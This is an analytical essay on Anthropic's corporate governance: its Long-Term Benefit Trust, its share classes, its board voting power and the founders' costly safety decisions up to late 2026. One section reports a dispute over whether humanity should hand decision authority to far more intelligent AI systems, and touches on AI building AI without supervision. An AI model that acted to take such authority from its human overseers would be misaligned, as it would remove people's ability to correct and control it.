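Critics on opposite sides have disbelieved what Anthropic says about AI's dangers. In October 2025, Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, which argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the public dispute with the White House that followed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Critics in the safety movement have accused it of nearly the reverse, saying that Anthropic talks about danger to keep their support and then plays it down with investors or lawmakers. The two sides can't both be right about what the company is hiding, but another essay could not talk either of them out of its suspicion.

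Small lapses in candour matter more when people have to rely on trust. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for being evasive about its easily checked links to effective altruism, the movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. The author thought that Anthropic cared about safety and invested heavily in it, but now trusted it less to be honest when the stakes were higher. Evasions about trivial things are among the few that an outsider can catch, so they deserve attention even if companies often fudge their associations and remain honest about serious things.

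Former employees could tell the public a good deal about what the founders really prioritise, but for a time Anthropic had severance agreements that barred some of them from criticising the company. At least some of these agreements also forbade them to mention the ban. Carlsmith lists the agreements among the controversies he considered before joining. In July 2024 McCandlish said that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses. This made it easier for former employees to speak, but he said it only after the agreements had become public.

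This argument weakens the case for delegating to people with similar aims, because that case depends on the public having some idea of the founders' aims. It does not show that those aims are bad, since an outsider who cannot tell sincere founders from insincere ones has little basis for calling them either safe or fraudulent.

### Contested beliefs with votes behind them

Even if the founders are entirely sincere, relying on their fear of catastrophe also means relying on their other beliefs, including some that many people reject. One of those beliefs became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026, about a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

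Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare the idea to self-driving cars, arguing that once machines clearly drive more safely, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Critics told her that this reasoning is a slippery slope to giving up free will.

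Mills also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

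Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposed, and AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He thought even some tasks might need limits, especially building new AI models without enough human supervision. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

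Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are mostly compatible with his reply, since turning over a medical decision differs from turning over a government. The difficult cases fall between the two, such as an AI system that is given the task of allocating hospital beds and thereby decides who gets treated.

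Anthropic has to take positions on such cases when it decides how Claude should behave towards people who disagree with it. A spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That is reassuring for now, but the company's leaders could change their minds and then change the training, and public shareholders who objected could not outvote the founders.

The dispute is poor evidence that the founders plan any handover. Some of the loudest objections came from executives at OpenAI and Meta, who compete with Anthropic and have contested beliefs of their own, as any group in charge of such a company would. A body with the power to stop the founders would not be neutral either, but two groups would then have to accept an unusual belief before it shaped a widely used technology.

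### Motives and strategy

Defenders of Anthropic often complain that its critics infer bad motives from a disagreement about strategy. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe will see building a more capable model as close to unforgivable, and conclude that anyone who does it has stopped caring. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may think the same model is justified by the influence it brings over how the industry develops. If the founders' estimate is closer to 10%, they could be sincere and still do most of what their critics hold against them.

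Carlsmith's impression was that Anthropic's leaders and staff were typically much less worried about misalignment than he was. He treated this as a difference in worldview and did not conclude that they were dishonest.

In an interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky also disputed a premise that many critics share, that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If other companies do not want to slow down, few of them would follow Anthropic's example if it paused. He thought Anthropic was managing to compete and put safety first, although he believed humanity was handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as possible.

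Critics can reply without claiming to know the leaders' motives. Leaders who honestly follow the evidence should sometimes change their views in ways that make life harder for their company. If each change were independent and equally likely to help or hurt the company, the probability of six convenient changes in a row would be 1 in 64. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, sees such a pattern across the industry. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying he could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies break promises of expensive safety measures when it is time to pay for them.

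That calculation is less damning than it looks. People collecting broken promises tend to overlook the kept ones, and a single piece of bad news can justify several changes at once. For example, governments' failure to regulate AI weakens the case for every promise Anthropic made in the hope of encouraging regulation. A fairer count would list all the company's major changes of position before judging which were convenient.

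Clearing the founders of bad faith would answer only part of the criticism. Sincere people can still give in to temptation, and seven honest founders can all make the same mistake. To answer these concerns, defenders need to show that Anthropic will accept a serious loss when its own judgement calls for one, or that somebody else can make it do so. In April 2026 Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant loss to itself. The pause in general releases that the company announced that November is an obvious candidate, depending on how long it lasts and how much business the company loses.

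## The case that the trust, the board and the founders check one another

Anthropic's defenders also argue that if sincere founders make mistakes, other people at the company already have the power to overrule them. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust elects most of the directors. The founders elect the rest, and it would be hard to abolish the trust without the founders' votes. If this works, nobody has to depend entirely on the character of the founders or the trustees, because each group limits what the other can do.

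Whether this arrangement works depends on its detailed rules. Anthropic disclosed these in stages between 2023 and 2026, and changed some of them when it sold shares to the public.

### A committee that became a trust

The idea behind the trust is as old as the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the contracts for its first big funding round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect directors. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for flaws in the design and to search for members. In 2023 it turned the committee into a trust and created the Class T stock for it.

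Anthropic's reasoning starts from the fact that in an ordinary company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and many companies also pay directors in stock. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by negotiating a price, but someone who suffers in an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the company. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and Anthropic thought AI might produce larger ones than ever before. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can consider outsiders' interests, but outsiders still cannot punish directors who don't. The trust is meant to fill this gap by making most directors answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

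The trust gained its power gradually. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the schedule, which they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years regardless. The delay left time to correct mistakes, and Anthropic thought a young company often works best with few people to consult. The board has since grown to seven seats, so the trust's majority is now four.

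The trust's directors have rarely been a majority of the sitting board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, lists them as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so the trust seems to have had four directors for about a month. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

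### The trustees

The trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, each for a one-year term. Before they appoint anyone, they must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views.

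Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined that October. The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

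The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, but their only direct power over the company is to elect and remove directors. The prospectus explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They also have a right to advance notice of certain actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

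A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. That is a stronger power than a right to advance notice, which lets trustees press their directors to vote against a deal but does not let them veto it. If the Journal was describing a separate veto, Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust left it out.

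### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of stock because it wanted to separate ownership from control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, describes the classes as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, public shareholders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
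| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Popular AI warns against adding the founders' power to the trust's as if they were percentages of one vote, because the Class F share gives no say over the trust's directors and the Class T share does not count in general votes. Selling more Class A stock does not weaken the founders' power or the trust's.

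The founders' voting majority is newer than the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve it before the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20. Extra votes for some shareholders are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is unusual because an independent trust elects most of the board.

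### Seven seats on the board

The offering changed who elects the directors. Before it, ordinary and preferred shareholders each elected some of them. Preferred shareholders are typically venture investors whose stock carries special rights.

| Director | Elected before the offering by | Elected now by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Ordinary shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
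| Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital | Preferred shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | The trust | The trust |
| Empty seat (late October 2026) | The trust | The trust |

The important change is to Razavi's seat, which Anthropic created in 2023 so that investors would always have a representative on the board. She may continue to represent them, but the founders can now replace her. Investors have therefore lost the only seat they could fill without the founders, and only the trust can still put somebody on the board against the founders' wishes.

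The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the prospectus. Both owe their seats to the trust rather than to the founders, which is a good sign. Neither comes from AI research, but Narasimhan has other relevant experience. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said when he joined that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most regulated industries. He knows what it is like to need somebody else's permission before selling a product, but Anthropic does not normally need this committee's consent for a release.

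Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on another committee, which handles nominations to the board and can challenge the trust's choices. The Nasdaq stock exchange ordinarily requires independent directors to oversee nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules, so the trust's power allows her to sit on the committee.

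That challenge applies to one of the trust's four seats. 凤凰网 reported that when the trustees choose someone for this "designated" seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Employees presumably vote through their Class E stock. The founders have none, so they cannot vote, but they run the company where the voters work.

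The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three seats without a challenge, the same number as the founders. Suppose for simplicity that directors always vote with whoever put them on the board, and that employees decide who gets the designated seat. The trust then has three votes, the founders three and the employees one. Winning takes four votes, so any two of these groups can win together but none can win alone. Each group has a third of the voting power on the Banzhaf index, a standard measure that counts how often a group's votes are decisive. If the trust fully controlled four seats, it would have all the voting power.

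Employees have less power than this suggests, because they vote only if the committee objects and only on a choice the trustees have made. Directors also have a legal duty to use their own judgement. But the calculation helps explain why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and the employees together can overrule the trust. It is hard to guess which side employees would take. Many joined because of the safety mission and might turn against founders who seemed to have abandoned it. They also work for those founders and often own shares that would lose value in a long delay.

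The nominating committee may be easier to get around than it looks. A board usually decides who sits on its committees, so four determined directors elected by the trust could probably replace a committee that kept obstructing the trustees, but only once the fourth had joined the board.

### How the trust could stop a release

If Dario Amodei approved a new model and the trustees thought the decision reckless, they could not order him to withdraw it. They could talk to him and, if that failed, take their objections to the directors. If all four of the trust's directors agreed, they could outvote the other three and order him to stop. They could also dismiss him.

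With a majority of four to three, the trust's directors can lose a vote if even one of them dissents. If each of the four has an 80% chance of agreeing with the trustees, and each decides independently, all four will agree only about 41% of the time. One of the other three directors might join them, most likely Razavi, because she is not a founder. Otherwise the trustees would have to remove a director who disagreed and elect a new one, which takes time. If that director held the designated seat, the nominating committee could send the removal to the employees, and then perhaps do the same with the replacement.

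By then the model might have been on sale for weeks. The trust is better suited to slower conflicts, such as whether the company spends enough on security or needs a different chief executive. Anthropic seems to have intended this. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions, but that the trust could, for example, make sure leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

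When all its seats are filled, the trust gives Anthropic a formal check on its founders, because a majority of directors can overrule the chief executive and the founders cannot dismiss that majority. So critics who say the founders answer to nobody are wrong about the rules. But the check works only if four people act together against the managers they work with, and it fails if one is missing.

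### What an empty seat can do

Loops found that the chief executive broke ties on the board under the charter in force before the offering. This made the empty seat matter in a way it would not at most companies.

Suppose the directors voted on whether to hold back a model while Kreps's seat was empty. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan wanted to hold it back, and the Amodeis and Razavi wanted to release it, the vote would be 3–3. Dario Amodei could then break the tie in favour of release. A fourth trust director in that seat who agreed with the first three would have made the vote 4–3 for holding the model back.

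A tied motion to hold back a model would ordinarily fail even without a casting vote, since it lacks a majority. The casting vote matters more when management needs the board's approval. Under the safety policy, for example, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would impose most of the risk anyway. If the empty seat had left the board tied, Amodei could have supplied the board's approval with his casting vote, but he would still have needed the trustees' approval.

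The chief executive could break a tie only if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. A motion to dismiss him would presumably be such a conflict.

Anthropic had to amend its charter again to create the Class E and Class F stock for the offering, and it may have dropped the casting vote at the same time. The example applies to the present board only if the casting vote survived. Either way, the trustees can regain their majority by filling the empty seat, although if it is the designated seat, a challenge from the nominating committee could keep it empty for longer.

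### How hard it is to remove the trust

Anthropic called its trust an experiment and wanted a way to revise it if it went badly. The 2023 rules therefore let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

Early critics thought this might make the arrangement worthless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few big investors could abolish the trust, trustees might never dare to annoy them. The same fear resurfaced in June 2026, before the offering, when *Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported on a critique that Wall Street would be able to veto the company's safety mission.

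The founders' share changes the calculation. The Financial Times has reported that removing the trust takes 85% of the votes. Suppose that this threshold survived the offering and that the Class F share counts towards it. Everybody else has at most 49.9% of the votes between them, so investors cannot remove the trust if the founders object. The founders cannot do it alone either. They would need another 34.9 percentage points, and

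34.9 / 49.9 ≈ 0.70,

so about 70% of the remaining votes would have to go their way.

The true figure is probably a little lower, because the founders' Class A shares, about a tenth of the company, also count. Roughly a third of all shares are non-voting Class N shares, so the founders' Class A shares carry about 15% of the Class A votes, or 7% of all votes. With their Class F votes, the founders have about 57.5% of the total, and they would need about 65% of everyone else's votes.

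If the Class F share does not count, the founders' position is much less secure. Blocking an 85% majority takes more than 15% of the votes, which is almost exactly what their ordinary shares give them. If they give most of those shares away, as they have promised, they could then lose the power to block unless they keep the votes. Keeping them is possible in principle, since Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

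A split among the founders would also make the trust harder to remove. If a majority of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Removal would then require 85% of the Class A votes instead of about 70%.

So the offering may have protected the trust from investors by making it depend more on the founders. This is usually an improvement, since the founders set the trust up and investors are more likely to resent it. But the trust would be easiest to remove in the kind of dispute Anthropic created it for, where the trustees want to stop something profitable and the founders do not. Investors would then have good reason to side with the founders, who might be able to win 65% or 70% of the remaining votes.

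According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed from the trust to somebody who did not share the mission. But the company would lose a body whose members have no financial reason to interpret those provisions generously.

### Why its designers expect it to work

The lawyers who drafted the trust worried that founders with unlimited power might become reckless, and that trustees might too. Five people whom no shareholder elected, with nothing of their own at stake, could do enormous damage to a company by choosing bad directors. Morley and colleagues therefore describe a balance between the trustees' independence and their accountability. Trustees choose their successors but must consult the company. They serve for only a year at a time, so their colleagues often have to decide whether to keep them. The company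 can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

Many of these limits restrain the trustees more than the founders. Someone who worries mainly about AI companies racing ahead will dislike that. But a founder who expects interference from unaccountable trustees will resist creating a trust or will fill it with friends. Founders may give trustees real power only if that power is limited. By the same logic, the employee vote can stop trustees from installing a hostile director whom neither the nominating committee nor the staff will accept, but it leaves them free to fill the trust's other three seats.

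The designers also expect the trust to influence decisions without using its powers. A director who wants to keep her seat has to consider what the people who can remove her would think. If they are stockholders, she worries about profits, but if they are trustees with a duty to the public, she has a reason to ask awkward questions about safety even when no trustee is present. On this account, dismissals should be rare because directors and managers adjust their plans first.

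Trustees need information to use their powers well, and they can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. In the economists' model of formal and real authority, this access makes it easier for the principal to investigate. It helps only if trustees know what to ask for and have time to read the answers. Their time may be limited, since Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation and Stubbs is a professor.

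Morley and his co-authors are experts with an obvious interest, since Anthropic was their client. They did not oversell their work, though. They called the trust a modest experiment, and Anthropic wrote that it was not ready to hold the trust up as an example for others. Three years later the trust is stronger in some ways, with more board seats and a longer list of trustees whom the company's board did not choose. But the founders also have more votes than they had when the lawyers designed the trust.

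### Doubts about the trustees' independence

Critics have complained most often about secrecy. In October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appears to be a party, had been published. loops pointed out that the voting agreement might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. The Journal article in Bilanz also complained about undisclosed terms a few days before the prospectus appeared.

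The prospectus then disclosed more of the rules, and the employee vote shows why the critics were right to care about them. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's 2023 announcement would have concluded that the trust could fill all its seats as it pleased. A check meant to reassure the public cannot do so unless the public knows how it works, even though companies often keep contracts private for ordinary rather than sinister reasons.

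How the trustees were chosen is a second cause for suspicion. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the structure "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The objection is weaker now that only Shah remains from that first group. It still has some force because people tend to choose successors they find congenial, and these trustees have to ask the chief executive's opinion first. A one-year term also makes it easy to drop a troublesome colleague quietly by not re-electing them.

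Cuéllar's move to an executive job is more awkward. Trustees lose nothing from a long delay while they serve, but a trustee who might like to work for the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and few employers can pay as well. A single case doesn't show that anyone's judgement suffered, and Anthropic may simply have hired a capable person it already knew. Regulators often make officials wait before joining a company they supervised, and a similar rule would make the trustees' independence more credible.

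Another criticism is that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety. Of the original five, Christiano was the best known for technical research in the field. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls Anthropic's rival. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

How much this matters depends on the decision. Bernanke does not need to understand a neural network to notice that executives are making excuses, and he has more experience than almost anyone of acting in a crisis. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following evidence against the prevailing wisdom of his field, which would be a useful habit in a trustee. But a dispute over a release might depend on whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability. Trustees who cannot judge that themselves will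 have to rely on others, and Anthropic's own staff would be the most convenient choice. The trustees could use their right to resources to hire independent experts, but filling the fifth place with a safety researcher would be simpler.

People who have served on the trust speak well of it. When Robinson left, he said in an Anthropic announcement that he had been impressed by how far the leaders' and trustees' commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. He had seen much more than outside critics have, but a departing trustee with serious misgivings would be more likely to say nothing than to air them in the company's own announcement.

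There is no publicly known case in which the trust overruled management. Critics treat this as a sign of weakness, while supporters can say that an effective check rarely needs to be used. The absence of a known case fits both explanations, so it is poor evidence for either, especially since the trust had four sitting directors only briefly. The known examples of its influence are less forceful. In 2026, the trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. That suggests that managers tell the trustees about important decisions early enough for their opinions to count, though the managers might have limited the release without this advice.

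The empty board seat is better evidence, because filling it was the trustees' own responsibility and a routine use of their main power. They left it empty for at least five months, while Anthropic prepared to go public and sought voting control for its founders. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate or waiting for the new rules to be finalized. But if they had expected to have to outvote the founders one day, they would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly.

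## What the founders did when caution was costly

As far as outsiders know, the trust has never overruled the founders, so Anthropic's conduct so far mostly reflects what the founders chose to do. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Six decisions made between 2022 and 2026, including one in which he took the money, help to test that claim.

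A sacrifice is good evidence of conviction only if founders without conviction would have refused to make it. Suppose a careful act costs the company *c*, and looking careful is worth *G* to its business. Sincere founders also put a value *s* on making AI safer. They will act carefully whenever *c* is below *G* + *s*, while founders who only want to look careful will do so only when *c* is below *G*. The act therefore tells the two apart only if

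*G* < *c* < *G* + *s*.

With *G* at 3 and *s* at 4, both kinds of founder would make a sacrifice of 2, only sincere founders would make one of 5, and neither kind would make one of 10. So small sacrifices are weak evidence of sincerity, and refusing to give up everything doesn't prove that founders are insincere. Nobody outside Anthropic can put real numbers on these quantities, but outsiders can often judge whether the company gave up more than it could expect to gain from the good publicity.

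### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it later explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, once it judged that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

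Amodei has since said he feared an early release would start a race between companies, and that waiting probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer chatbots. At the time, the trust did not exist and no written rule required the delay, because the company did not adopt its safety policy until September 2023.

Holding the model back is fairly good evidence of conviction, because few people outside the company knew it existed and the decision did little for Anthropic's reputation at the time. The eventual release was also consistent with the reason for waiting, which was to avoid starting a race, since OpenAI had already started one.

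But the founders did not know in 2022 how much they were giving up. Even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and its popularity surprised the people who built it. Anthropic may have expected to lose a few months of modest sales. Any judgment of the founders' motive should rest on the loss they expected, which was probably much smaller than the loss they can now describe in interviews.

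They also had an ordinary reason to wait. A young company with an untried product might have wanted more testing even if its leaders had never thought about catastrophe. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that having the best model on the market for longer was a clear economic advantage, but that safety researchers became more confident in a model the longer they could test it.

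### Money from the Gulf

In the same TIME article, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, said he thought Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the leading developers. He wondered what compromises it would accept when it needed more money to do so.

In 2024, Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national security grounds, as CNBC reported at the time. In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a memo leaked to WIRED that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it, but he called the idea that no bad person should ever benefit from Anthropic's success a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without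 some of it.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead another in February 2026. No rule prevented the founders from accepting the money.

Amodei wanted investors who would have no control over Anthropic, and he still opposed building the largest AI data centres in the Gulf, because governments there could seize or exploit them. Accepting investment is different from building data centres there, because a shareholder without votes cannot take a model. But Amodei recognized that the hope of further investment would give these governments some soft power over Anthropic, whatever the contracts allowed.

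The memo is a problem for the argument that founders' conviction is a safeguard, because Amodei did not have to abandon his beliefs to write it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and the same belief can justify taking money from authoritarian governments to stay ahead of worse ones. Founders who think the world is safer with their company in the lead will count any large loss of money as a loss of safety too. Their conviction may then push them towards the less cautious choice, and more strongly when more money is at stake.

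### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defense department in July 2025. According to a summary of the later court ruling in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

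Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* records. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that this ruling supports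 restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further challenge.

The $200 million contract was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. The larger danger was that contractors would stop using Claude altogether and that other parts of the government would act against the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic included the dispute among the risks it described to investors before its share offering.

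凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article by The Information, reports that some existing shareholders complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about threats as serious as the Pentagon conflict. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The founders did not yet have the Class F share, so they resisted their investors without the voting control they later asked for.

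No law required Anthropic to refuse. The two limits were in its contract, but it could have agreed to remove them. Its status as a public benefit corporation made refusing safer, because shareholders would have found it harder to sue directors for putting the mission first. But Israel told TIME that this status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

The refusal also had a commercial benefit, as sympathy for the company helped make Claude the top free app in Apple's American store within days. But Amodei could hardly have counted on that when he refused a government that was openly threatening him. Of the six decisions, this one fits worst with the idea that the founders are careful only when it is profitable.

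The episode is still limited evidence about catastrophic risk. Domestic surveillance mainly threatens civil liberties, and many people oppose it without expecting AI to escape human control. The objection to autonomous weapons is closer to the founders' main worry, because Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for such use. Anthropic gave up a customer, but in both cases it could keep building more powerful models and competing with other AI companies.

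### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

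Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos, which describes the model's test results, that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Management decided to withhold it, though the trustees reportedly encouraged the decision.

Anthropic relaxed the limits in stages. In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). It expected many rivals to have models of this kind within six to twelve months, perhaps without similar safeguards. Later in 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same model with strict filters on biology and hacking. Customers complained about the filters. The staged release therefore looks like the head start for defenders that Anthropic had promised, and the later sales did not break that commitment.

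How much the restriction cost Anthropic is harder to work out. The company was short of computing power, and Mythos was expensive to run. If Anthropic could have served only a few dozen large customers at first anyway, limiting access to a few dozen organisations cost it little. The announcement was also very good advertising. Large companies learned from it that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell, and some of the richest potential buyers got to use that model.

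The danger was still real. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software, and a careless release could have done enormous damage, for which people would have blamed Anthropic. To avoid that blame, even founders with no particular fear of catastrophe might have held back a product likely to cause a famous disaster within weeks, so the case is clearer evidence of good judgement than of conviction.

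### Images and video

Anthropic's decision to save computing power by not building image and video generators is the weakest evidence of conviction among the six. The decision cost Anthropic money only if those products would have earned more than other uses of the same chips, and Anthropic was earning a great deal by using its chips to serve programmers and businesses.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after building a popular video generator, Sora. In March 2026, it announced that it would shut Sora down as it moved resources to other work. Nobody took that as proof that OpenAI was unusually concerned about catastrophe. Anthropic avoided some harms, such as fake videos of real people, but a company trying only to make money could have made the same choice.

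### The six-week delay

The founders had much more to lose when they slowed down their main product. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest could not be aligned, and that Amodei was evidently not concerned enough to delay the share offering.

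The October prospectus did little to answer him. Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would unilaterally accept independent evaluators inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. By his account, the company also told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. The condition on slowing down was consistent with Anthropic's earlier position, reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had slowed.

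Then, on November 30, ten days after the offering closed, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

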